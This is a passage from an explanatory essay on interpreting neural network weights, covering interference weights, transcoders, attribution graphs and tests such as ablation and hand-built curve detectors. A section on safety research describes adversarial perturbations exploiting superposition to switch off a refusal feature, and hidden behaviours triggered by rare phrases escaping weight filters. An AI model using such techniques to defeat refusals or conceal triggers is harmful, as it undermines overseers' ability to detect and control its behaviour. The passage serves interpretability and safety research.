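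On the direct path, the largest weight from "IN" to any token is the one to "utions". In the entire training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight changes the predictions, it makes them worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner, Wu and Batson sorted the weights by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top group and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The top tokens were all plausible capitalised endings.

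This example is strong evidence because both ends of the connection are tokens, so no dictionary is involved. With SAE or transcoder features, a puzzling weight might mean only that the dictionary is poor or the labels are wrong.

In other cases, sorting weights by size works well. One transcoder feature in the same model is active on Chinese text. Its largest positive weights to the output promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European" and "fran". These weights are helpful, and re-sorting them by effectiveness barely changes the list.

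The results are less clear-cut for feature 3013, which responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script. These weights are ineffective or harmful, and sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list. But the most harmful weights also have fairly high effectiveness, so they stay mixed in with the helpful ones.

The same pattern appeared in a sample of 1,111 weights from all six families. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, the moderately effective ones were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Sorting by size gave a much smaller gap, and some families had none. There was no natural cut-off, though. For the weights from "IN", effectiveness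 varied by ten orders of magnitude without splitting into two groups.

### How many weights can we remove?

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a model simple enough to read in full. Turner, Wu and Batson removed weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the lowest, and measured the loss on new text:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
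|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The full model's loss is 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the tokens. Even the largest rise in the table is only about 1.4% of that 4.94-nat improvement. Removing the smallest weights first worked far worse at every level. Performance was much worse with only 1% of the virtual weights left, which is about as many weights as the original model has parameters.

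These results support discarding weights, but 50 million is still far too many to read. A better filter might not help much, because many of the weights are useful. In a random sample of 7,765, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, about 13% had no effect and the rest were harmful. Many values were too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but tens of percent of the weights were clearly helpful.

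The benefit is very uneven, however. Turner, Wu and Batson estimate from their sample that 2.43% of the weights provide 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% provide 99%. For the whole model, that would be roughly 8 million and 45 million weights. These figures come from removing one weight at a time, so they don't guarantee that a model with only those weights would work. If two weights can compensate for each other, removing either one may have little effect even though removing both would do harm.

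Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that the main problem is the choice of units. The same computation might need far fewer connections if, for example, it used parts of speech instead of individual tokens. A later section covers another option, which is to train a model to have few connections from the start.

Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into simpler components. Many versions assume that these components add up to the original weights. Olah and colleagues doubt that this holds in general. Suppose two features share one number, as in $h = f_1 - f_2$, and both need doubling. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but separate weights of 2 for each feature would add up to 4. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition separates real connections from interference in a model where the interference is known.

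### Learning which weights to keep

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, let gradient descent find the important weights. Their method gives every weight a score and repeats three steps:

1. Choose at random a number $k$ of weights to keep.
2. Multiply each weight by a mask value between 0 and 1. The mask is $\sigma(S_w + c_k)$, where $S_w$ is the weight's score, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the constant $c_k$ makes all the mask values add up to $k$.
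3. Run the masked model and adjust the scores to lower its loss.

Because $k$ keeps changing, the scores have to work for both small and large sets. This produces a single ranking in which each smaller set is contained in the next larger one.

They tried the method on the toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Their only change was to keep $W_{\text{down}}$ fixed at random values, which was the most reliable way to reproduce the behaviour that Olah and colleagues had described. In a stricter test, they kept the top $k$ weights, set all the others to zero at once and measured the loss. This test includes the interactions that removing weights one at a time misses.

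Matryoshka attribution did much better than the four low-compute measures, and so did expected gradients, an existing method that averages gradients at random points between the full and ablated models. When Arora and colleagues compared precision with the total single-weight loss effect recovered, both methods came close to a ranking based on the true effects. On the stricter test, Matryoshka attribution had the cleanest curve. It removed enough interference that some of its reduced models had a lower loss than the full model.

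This result is encouraging, but the method trains its scores on almost the same quantity that the stricter test measures. The method also needs a score for every virtual weight, which is easy for 16,384 weights and impractical for $10^{14}$. The result is still compatible with the pessimism about better filters for the one-layer language model. By design, only about 1% of the toy model's possible connections are real, so a good filter can leave a very sparse network. Nobody knows whether the language model's real connections are equally sparse.

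### How much to trust a large weight

A large virtual weight is part of the model's computation and has the calculated effect on the target's input when both features are active, but the model does not necessarily rely on it. The Chinese feature shows that large weights can lead directly to the right interpretation, and methods that project features onto the vocabulary depend on cases like this. But even the largest weight on a list may only do harm, as the weight from "IN" to "utions" shows.

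It therefore makes sense to start with the large weights and check each one before using it in an explanation. The simplest check is whether the two features are ever active together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* notes that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many pairs of connected features were never active together in millions of tokens. Negative weights need a different check because a perfect inhibitor is never active together with its target, even though its weight matters. We can remove the upstream feature's contribution and see whether the target switches on. For a weight to a logit, we can check whether the token is ever a plausible continuation when the source feature is active.

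### Can safety research ignore interference?

Olah and colleagues think that whether interference weights matter depends on the goal. For alignment, which they regard as the priority for interpretability, they care most about the real weights, because interference is essentially noise that training would remove if the model had more room. They think it quite likely that alignment researchers can ignore interference weights, or at least that these matter much less than real ones. But they aren't fully convinced, and they suggest that whether a whole model can be explained from its weights may depend on whether interference weights can be ignored.

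The main argument against ignoring interference comes from adversarial examples, inputs with small deliberate changes that make a network give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that interference is small on ordinary data but can be large in the worst case. An attacker can alter many unrelated features that share the target's space. If 50 such features each have an interference weight of 0.1 to the target, raising each activation by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the target's input. This would also explain why the changes often look like random noise. The paper's experiments on toy models and the image classifier ResNet18 support the claim that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examines the same mechanism in classifiers where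 researchers know the direction for each class and can measure the interference exactly.

An attack of this kind could matter for alignment as well as robustness if it switched off a feature that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. An explanation based only on the real weights would describe how the model normally refuses but omit how the attack prevents refusal.

The filters can also discard real weights along with the interference. Effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over ordinary text, so a connection that matters only in very rare situations scores close to zero. Suppose a weight lowers the loss by 1 nat on one token in a billion. Its helpfulness is $10^{-9}$, less than a tenth of what each weight in the one-layer model would contribute if they all contributed equally. A hidden behaviour triggered by a rare phrase could depend on such a weight, and the phrase might not appear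 even once in the 537 million tokens used to measure effectiveness.

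## Recognising what the weights leave out

Even if researchers could remove every interference weight, leaving only connections that are useful to the model, they could still misinterpret those connections. Expanded weights leave out the non-linear steps between layers. Virtual weights don't show which positions attention heads attend to or how often each source is active. And if the features come from a transcoder, the weights describe the transcoder, which may not work the same way as the model.

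### Opposite effects that cancel

Neuron 345 in mixed3b, a boundary detector in InceptionV1, receives input from both kinds of high-low frequency detector, so it responds whether the texture changes from fine to smooth or from smooth to fine. Conv2d2 89, two layers back, strongly affects those detectors. Yet in *Visualizing Weights*, the expanded weights from conv2d2 89 to the boundary detector are close to zero.

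A small version of the circuit shows why. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the activations of a fine-texture neuron on the left and right of an edge. Two intermediate detectors respond to the two directions of change, and the boundary neuron adds them up:

$$A = \text{ReLU}(x_L - x_R), \qquad B = \text{ReLU}(x_R - x_L), \qquad \text{boundary} = A + B$$

| Fine texture | $A$ | $B$ | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
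| Left only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Expanded weights leave out the ReLUs. The left side reaches the boundary neuron through $A$ with a weight of 1 and through $B$ with a weight of −1, so its expanded weight is 0, and the same is true of the right side. This implies that fine texture has no effect on the boundary neuron, even though it is the only thing in this circuit that affects it. More texture on the left excites the neuron if the left side is finer and inhibits it if the right side is finer.

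We can notice this by summing the absolute values of the routes as well as the routes themselves. Here the absolute values sum to 2 and the routes sum to 0. A large gap isn't proof, because many unimportant routes with random signs also produce one. We then need to check whether the intermediate neurons are active on the same inputs. If they are, the routes do cancel. If they are active on different inputs, as $A$ and $B$ are, the expanded weight is misleading.

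*Visualizing Weights* suggests three remedies but doesn't report results for any of them. The first is to find the largest gradient that any input can produce between the two neurons, which is 1 in the example. The second is to take the gradient on one image. The third is to collect gradients from many images and factorise them into a few typical cases, since averaging them would give zero again. The factorisation has to keep each image's coefficient non-negative, because the two cases here, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are exact opposites and would otherwise merge into one factor.

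All three remedies need inputs as well as weights. It is often simpler to read the connections one layer at a time, without expanding across the non-linear step. This requires labelling the intermediate neurons, but it makes the two opposing groups easy to see.

### Where attention looks

As the earlier formula for an attention head shows, the weights determine what the head would move from one token to another, but the text affects how much it moves. This matters little for a feature that responds to the current token, but a great deal for one that depends on information from elsewhere in the text, such as whether the text has already mentioned a person or whether a newline is in code or prose. Such a feature may be active on a token in one text and inactive on the same token in another, so WeightLens usually can't describe it.

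CircuitLens, the second method in *Circuit Insights*, adds the missing information from real text:

1. It draws 100 activations from the feature's whole range, favouring the strong ones, which are rare.
2. For each activation, it multiplies the attention scores by the fixed part of each connection to find how much each earlier token contributed through each head. It keeps the outliers and hides the other tokens, apart from the one that activates the feature.
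3. It can also trace the feature's effect on the next 15 tokens that the model generates.
4. It groups texts in which the same upstream features and heads contributed. If features A, B and C contribute in one text and B, C and D in another, they share two of four contributors, so their similarity is 0.5.
5. A language model describes each group and combines the descriptions.

Feature 91 in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B is active on "on" and certain verbs, which suggests that it has to do with grammar. CircuitLens found that the feature mainly makes the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". In one text about research, the tokens that contributed to its activation included "work" and "conducted".

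The grouping can also show that a feature has several causes. Features had an average of 1.05 groups in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7 and 2.8 in layer 12. If a feature has four or five groups, a single ranked list of its weights probably mixes several circuits. The count depends on the clustering settings, though, and some groups seem to be parts of the same circuit.

CircuitLens needs a dataset, so it lacks the advantage that made WeightLens attractive. Its best descriptions came from a dataset of 2.3 billion tokens, although those from 24 million tokens were still competitive. Adding the tokens that WeightLens had found made the results less sensitive to the choice of dataset.

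### What a graph of one prompt adds

An attribution graph gives a fuller account of how the model processes a single prompt. In the version by Ameisen and colleagues, the attributions described earlier connect the tokens, active features, reconstruction errors and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour explained.

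The result gives each source's exact contribution on that prompt, but it doesn't show whether the same connections matter on other prompts. It also takes the attention scores as given. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". It leaves out the main step in the induction motif, in which a head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

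If a word clearly matters but has hardly any influence in the graph, the graph may be missing an attention step. Ameisen and colleagues studied an 18-layer model that completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, "National" had very little influence on the output. The researchers suspect that the word mostly affected which positions the attention heads attended to.

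To explain the attention itself, we need weights between *pairs* of features. If $\mathbf{d}_k$ is the decoder vector of a feature at the current token and $\mathbf{d}_l$ that of a feature at an earlier one, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives their effect on a head's score as

$$(W_Q\,\mathbf{d}_k) \cdot (W_K\,\mathbf{d}_l)$$

These coefficients are fixed, but a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 268 million of them for every head. In a single prompt with 100 features active at each of two tokens, only 10,000 pairs can affect the score between those tokens. In one of the paper's examples, one pair was much stronger than all the others. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) also explained attention scores through feature interactions and added them to attribution graphs.

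The explanation isn't always that short. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that a score can depend on the balance of many positive and negative pairs. It also notes that the features that matter most for what a head moves aren't necessarily the ones that determine where it attends. A large weight through a head is therefore not evidence that the head will attend to the source. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a simpler case in a model with sparse attention. On a prompt about the opposite of "large", five key–query pairs carried 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the output "small".

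In one respect, the weights contain more than the graph. A standard attribution graph includes only active features, so it misses cases where it matters that a feature stayed off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and other features suppress them when the model recognises a name. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin". A suppressing connection has a negative weight whether or not its target is active, so the weights can suggest which inactive features to add to the graph.

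### Missing, split and mixed features

Virtual weights leave out whatever a dictionary fails to reconstruct, which can be a large part of the explanation. In one representative graph of the 18-layer model, 39% of the influence on the output came from reconstruction errors when Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, and 63% when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. When a request for malware had scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors. The researchers could see that features related to refusal were active but couldn't trace what had activated them.

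A simple check is to take an input that activates the target and add up the contributions from every known source. If they total 4 but the target receives 10, the known sources leave out most of the explanation for that input.

A transcoder can leave much more unexplained in some layers than in others. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 36 layers. When every layer had the same number of active features, the transcoder failed to explain about 5–12% of the variance in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the transcoder shift active features to the layers that needed them lowered the error in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The average error for the whole model can therefore be a poor guide to how well the dictionary covers the target's layer.

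Dictionaries can also divide the model's concepts unhelpfully. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because the dictionary had split "say 'during'" into narrower features. Larger dictionaries tended to split it further. In a ranked list of connections, these narrower features look like separate causes and may push other sources out of the top ten.

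In a related problem called feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a more general one on some inputs, so the general feature comes to represent something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Someone who labelled it "US cities" would wrongly expect its weights to apply to New York. We should be suspicious when the top connections include near-duplicates or when a feature fails to activate on an obvious example. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand, which helps but takes time and loses some detail.

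The decoder vectors may also mislead us about where a feature is built. Crosscoders are dictionaries trained on several layers at once, with a separate decoder vector for each layer. *fmxcoders* found that a feature's decoder vectors had similar lengths across layers, although on average only one or two layers effectively drove its activation.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the features affect the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in each MLP and trained a linear map to correct the output. This simple replacement reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves reconstruction without affecting behaviour much. Larger dictionaries didn't make the features more repeatable. In transcoders with about a million features,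 only 22,000 recurred in a second training run.

### Transcoders that learn different steps

In the informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) shows that a transcoder can be accurate on its training data and still compute the answer differently from the model. The model returns the absolute value of each position in its input, as $\text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$, and a transcoder normally recovers these two terms. When Olah made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder learned a special feature for that input.

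Suppose this feature is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes the same value to the first three outputs. On the input (1, 1, 1), leaving out the zeros, it correctly gives (1, 1, 1) using one active feature instead of three, which the sparsity penalty rewards. But if the first input falls to 0.8 and no other feature is active, all three outputs fall to 0.8, while the real model gives (0.8, 1, 1). If we read the transcoder's weights, we would find an interaction between three inputs that the model treats independently.

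Small changes to the input expose the error, and the Jacobian describes the effects of all such changes. When Olah penalised differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's, the special feature disappeared, although some other features were slightly rotated. He doesn't recommend forcing a perfect match in real models, because superposition probably adds small effects to the Jacobian that aren't worth reproducing.

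Olah also gives a reason not to be too pessimistic. A transcoder has to predict every layer's real output after a single non-linear step, which limits how far its method can differ from the model's. I find this less reassuring for cross-layer transcoders because of an example in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026). A LessWrong post on the same work describes the example in more detail.

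The researchers built a two-layer network for the function (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is. Each input is either 1 or −1. The first layer computes

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d-c-1) \end{aligned}$$

and the second computes $\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. If both XORs are true, the four numbers add up to 2 and the output is 1. If only one is true, they add up to 1 and the output is 0.

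A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each recognised one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. Its weights therefore connect the inputs to the answer in one step, although the network computes the XOR results first. A separate transcoder for each layer recovered both steps.

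The likely cause is that writing to another layer adds very little to the sparsity penalty, which usually depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Four vectors of length 1 concatenate into a vector of length 2, so the penalty for writing to four layers is roughly twice that for writing to one, whereas the penalty for four separate features would be roughly four times as large.

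The evidence from language models is suggestive. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers, while the separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers looked at how the model predicts "sell" in the text of the MIT software licence. The separate transcoders had a feature for lists of present-tense verbs, which was active on 11 of 20 new lists and none of 20 controls. Weakening this feature changed the prediction to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no matching feature, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation of the licence.

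The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows which circuit is right. Gemma may have memorised the text, and the separate transcoders may have invented the intermediate step. One reader objected that the licence example shows only that this transcoder missed a feature. Another argued that the difference matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on inputs other than 1 and −1. The researchers liked the suggestion but replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently. I think their stricter standard is right for questions about how a feature is built. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same point more generally, arguing that matching outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same output.

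Later results support only part of the explanation. In Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues also found more active features in the first layers than seemed necessary, and very few in the last ones. They attribute this to the small penalty for writing to later layers. But the number of active features peaked in layer 16, in the middle of the model, not at the start. The post's preferred remedy is to penalise each decoder vector's length separately. A reader who had tried this on Qwen 3 models reported that it made little difference to how the active features were spread over the layers.

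One warning sign is a layer in which many neurons are active but hardly any transcoder features are. It also helps to compare the circuit with one built from separate transcoders, although a disagreement doesn't show which is correct. Ameisen and colleagues accept that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a transcoder uses the same mechanism as the model, and they rely on interventions to check their circuits.

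### How often sources are active, and with what

We can't tell from a weight how often its source is active. Suppose source A has a weight of 2 and is active on one token in 100,000, while source B has a weight of 0.5 and is active on one in 100. If both have an activation of 1 when they are active, B's average contribution is 250 times as large. Some sources are never active. In one of the transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues trained, 41% of the features were not active in about 8 million tokens, but they have encoder and decoder vectors, so we can calculate virtual weights for them.

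Weights also don't show which sources occur together. Suppose two sources each have a weight of 0.6 and an activation of 1 when present, and the target activates only when its total input reaches 1. The two sources together activate the target, but if they never occur together, neither can activate it without other input, even though the weights are the same.

We can get this information only from data, and it depends on which data we use. A source that is common in code may be almost absent from news articles. *Circuit Insights* raises this as a problem for co-activation scores such as TWERA, which often differ greatly from the raw weights and depend on the texts that researchers use to calculate them.

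One good compromise is to limit the question to a narrow set of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features then made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, and from features for adding numbers that end in 7 and 8. No sum can have both pairs of final digits, so these must be alternative causes and not parts of a combination.

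The researchers also found mistakes in the labels once they had every possible input. Working from ordinary text, they had mislabelled one of the features for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. They had also struggled to tell whether some features responded to only a few numbers or just seemed to because those numbers were common in the dataset.

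## Testing the reading

A reading of the weights consists of two claims: that a feature responds to some property of the input, and that it does so because particular upstream features excite or inhibit it. The first claim is much easier to check, but confirming it doesn't confirm the second. If the car neuron responded to tarmac and shiny metal instead of wheels and windows, most of its strongest examples would still be photographs of cars.

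These are the main tests, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What it can refute | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset examples at every activation level | A wrong or overly narrow label | A wrong account of the causes |
| Synthetic inputs | A label that confuses two things that usually occur together, and some proposed circuits | Another circuit with the same responses |
| Removing an upstream feature or connection | The claim that this source matters | Other causes, and backups that hide an effect |
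| Editing weights to produce a predicted change | A wrong account of what a connection does | Mistakes about parts that the edit doesn't touch |
| Rebuilding the feature by hand | The claim that the known parts are enough | A different mechanism in the real network |

### Examples at every activation level

A researcher can't test a reading on the examples that suggested it, because the reading was chosen to fit them. New examples are a better test, as long as they include weaker activations like those that showed the guess about feature 479 was wrong.

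For one curve detector in mixed3b, the *Distill* group sampled the same number of images from each range of activations. Without seeing the activations, one researcher labelled over 800 of the images as curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation or unrelated images. The strongest activations reliably came from curves, but many of the weaker ones came from opposing curves or unrelated images.

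Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, so counting images would make the neuron look like a poor curve detector. The group instead estimated how much each label contributed to the neuron's average activation, and curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of it. Some of the other images were probably mislabelled, since attributions revealed faint curves in many of them. I treat that correction with some caution, because people who expect curves may find them in noisy pictures.

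### Inputs that separate two explanations

Many of the images that activate this curve detector most strongly contain clocks, so photographs alone may not show whether it responds to curves or clocks. A drawn arc can settle this because it contains a curve but no clock. Shapes for which the weights imply an unexpected response are an even better test. If the detector adds up short pieces of line along an arc, an angle should partly activate it whenever one side lies along that arc. The real detectors do respond to angles in this way.

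A few well-chosen inputs can even rule out a proposed circuit. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from addition. Suppose a feature receives input directly from the two numbers $a$ and $b$, so that its pre-activation is $h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$. Then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If the feature is active on 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left are above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. A feature that is active on every sum of 5 and on nothing else therefore can't get all its input directly from the two numbers. There must be an intermediate step, which a reading based only on direct weights would miss.

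### Removing a feature or a connection

To remove an upstream feature, we subtract its activation times its decoder vector. The virtual weight predicts exactly how much this changes the target's pre-activation. In the earlier worked example, feature B had a weight of 0.7 and an activation of 3, so removing it should lower the target's pre-activation by 2.1. On an input where B's activation is 1, the drop should be 0.7. Comparing predicted and measured drops on several inputs tests the value of the weight, whereas checking only that the target becomes less active would support almost any positive weight.

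Removing a single connection is harder in a transformer than in InceptionV1, where we can set one grid of weights to zero. A virtual weight isn't stored anywhere, and subtracting the upstream feature's vector affects everything that uses it. If a transcoder has replaced the downstream MLP, we can change the input to one feature without changing the input to the others. However, the direct effect in that replacement model follows from the formula for the virtual weight, so measuring it doesn't test the original model.

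The conclusions therefore depend on which model the researchers changed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) carried out all its interventions with the transcoders in place and judged the changes in the output by inspection. This can show what the features do in the replacement model, but not whether the original model uses the same circuit. A better test would remove the feature's vector from the original model and measure the effect with the target's encoder vector.

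Ameisen and colleagues made this comparison for many pairs of features. They used the attribution graph to calculate how much one feature influences another over all paths, then removed the upstream feature and measured the relative change in the downstream one. The two measures had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That's good evidence that the graphs identify the stronger influences. But the influence scores ignore sign, so the result can't show whether the graphs correctly separate excitation from inhibition.

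They also compared the effects of whole perturbations in the original model and in the prompt-specific replacement that the graph describes. One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 0.36 even if the predicted effect has the best possible size, so most of the early error seems to be in the direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, and the predicted size became especially unreliable. A failed prediction ten layers downstream is therefore weak evidence against a particular connection, and it makes more sense to measure the connection's target first.

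### What replaces the removed signal

Setting a signal to zero can create a situation that the network never normally encounters. Suppose a connection always carries a signal between 4.5 and 5.5. On an input where the signal is 5.5, setting it to zero changes it by 5.5, while replacing it with its average changes it by only 0.5. For a small change, the effect on the output $y$ is approximately

$$\Delta y \approx \frac{\partial y}{\partial c}\,(c' - c)$$

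where $c$ is the original signal and $c'$ is its replacement. With a replacement of zero, the connection looks eleven times as important as with the average. Most of that effect comes from removing a constant that the target's threshold already allows for.

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested how much this choice matters in a network small enough to check every connection. The network, flyvis, models 64 cell types in the fruit fly's visual system. Its wiring follows a map of the real brain, and training sets the remaining parameters so that the network can estimate motion in video. It has 604 connections between cell types, each with one strength shared by all neuron pairs of those types. Dhawan removed them one at a time, repeated every intervention three times, and compared the measured effects with estimates from gradients.

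| Estimate compared with the effect of average replacement | Finding the important connections (AUROC) | Ranking all the effects (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that zero replaces the signal | 0.933 | 0.126 |
| Assumes that the same average replaces the signal | 0.970 | 0.872 |

AUROC is the probability that an important connection gets a higher score than an unimportant one. The mismatched estimate still found most of the important connections, but its overall ranking was almost useless. Noise in the measurements can't explain this, since both estimates were compared with the same measured effects.

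The average also has to come from the right inputs. If researchers replace a signal with its average over the same video, that average still contains information about the video, so the replacement may not remove what they intended. Dhawan instead used the average from videos with other directions of motion.

### When something else takes over

A removal test can also make an important source look unimportant. Suppose feature A has an activation of 1 and contributes 1 to a target. A backup feature, $D = \text{ReLU}(1 - A)$, contributes the same amount when it is active. Normally D is 0, so the total is 1. If we remove A, D switches on and the total is still 1.

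When D is held at its original value of 0, the total falls to 0, which reveals the effect. Both results are correct. The first gives A's total effect on the target, and the second gives its direct effect, which is what a virtual weight describes. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed and prevent knock-on effects within the range of layers they edit. This works for testing the graph's connections, but it can't show how the model would respond without these restrictions.

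*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites earlier evidence that later components can compensate for a removed one, so the measured effect of the removal reflects this compensation as much as the component's role. It also warns that patching, which copies activations from one run into another, can instead exaggerate a component's importance.

A small effect is therefore hard to interpret. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for groups of transcoder features that represent languages and concepts in Gemma. Removing the most active features changed the output so little that the researchers could identify causal groups for only seven concepts, such as "dog" and "red". When they removed one language's group and strengthened another's, the model gave the intended answer only 27% of the time.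 Yet the groups included features that other researchers had found to be causal. Removing several suspected backup features together can help distinguish an unimportant feature from a redundant one.

Researchers often respond to small effects by intervening more strongly. Ameisen and colleagues usually set features to the negative of their original activation, a value they can't take in normal use. They also choose the range of layers with the largest effect, and they describe their validation as very coarse. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) strengthened a group of "reasoning" features with coefficients from 1 to 30, weakened a "copying" group with coefficients from −30 to −1, and looked for the values that worked best. This corrected the model's wrong answers in all the paper's examples. But with so many combinations, some may correct an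 answer by accident, and larger coefficients may push activations far outside their normal range. Researchers should choose the coefficients on one set of prompts and report results on another.

### Keeping only the circuit

We can also remove everything *except* the proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. This tests whether the listed parts are enough.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* tested its transcoder circuits by disrupting them and by restoring them. Adding noise to the paths with the largest attributions raised the model's loss, and the loss kept rising as the noise covered more of the circuit. This is weak evidence on its own, because adding noise to more and more features would probably hurt any model. The recovery test is stronger evidence. Restoring the circuit and only 3–4% of the features outside it, chosen for their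 high activations, nearly recovered the score for the right answer. A random circuit of the same size failed to do so even with all the outside features restored.

A broken network that responds far too strongly can pass a test that checks only whether enough of the response remains. Dhawan searched for small sets of cell types that preserve the tuning of T4 and T5, the fly's motion-detecting cells, and found them in 25 of 50 trained versions of flyvis. In six of those versions, Dhawan also required the size of the response to stay between a lower and an upper limit, and only two of the six sets still passed.

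### Editing weights to produce a predicted change

Most removal tests predict only that something will get worse. A good edit predicts what will change and what will stay the same.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, its attribution graph has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. As the graph predicted, this weakened the final-digit path and left the features for the size mostly intact, which supports the separate paths. The results don't support the explanation that the model gets the wrong digit by adding the remaining digit to itself. That would account for the 8, since 9 + 9 = 18, but suppressing the features for 9 should then give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, and the model answered 91.

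The best-known edit of this kind in InceptionV1 concerns the circuit for left-facing and right-facing animals. If the two pathways handle separate cases, removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck should affect how the network classifies right-facing animals and have little effect on left-facing ones. Removing a neuron is equivalent to setting all its outgoing weights to zero. Olah reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that the edit caused right-facing animals to be misclassified.

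This is stronger evidence than a drop in overall accuracy would be, because the reading predicted which images would fail. The more direct connections from eyes, fur and snouts didn't fully compensate. But Olah gives no error rates, and without a figure for left-facing animals it's hard to judge how specific the damage was.

The edit also tests how the network uses the detector, not how it builds the detector. To test how the network builds it, we could mirror the grid of weights from the head detectors to the head-and-neck neuron and leave the neuron's other input weights unchanged. If the reading is right, the neuron should then prefer a head on the wrong side of the neck. For a curve detector, rotating the orientations of its inputs and their grids of weights together should rotate the curve it prefers.

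### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

The most demanding test is to write the weights from scratch. If researchers understand how a network builds a feature, they should be able to build a working version of it without copying the original weights. The *Distill* group did this for the curve detectors. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending with the curve detectors.

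The program followed the sequence that the group had read from InceptionV1:

1. Gabor filters, which respond to striped patterns, feed simple line detectors called proto-lines.
2. Proto-lines feed more developed line detectors and early curve detectors.
3. Lines and early curves feed the final curve detectors.

As in the natural circuit, the weights are positive along the shape being built. A detector for an arch, for example, has positive weights from horizontal lines at the top and from sloping lines further down each side. A simple rule with this property, though not necessarily the one in the program, is

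$$W_{\phi \to \theta}(p) = g_\theta(p)\,\cos\!\big(2(\phi - \tau_\theta(p))\big)$$

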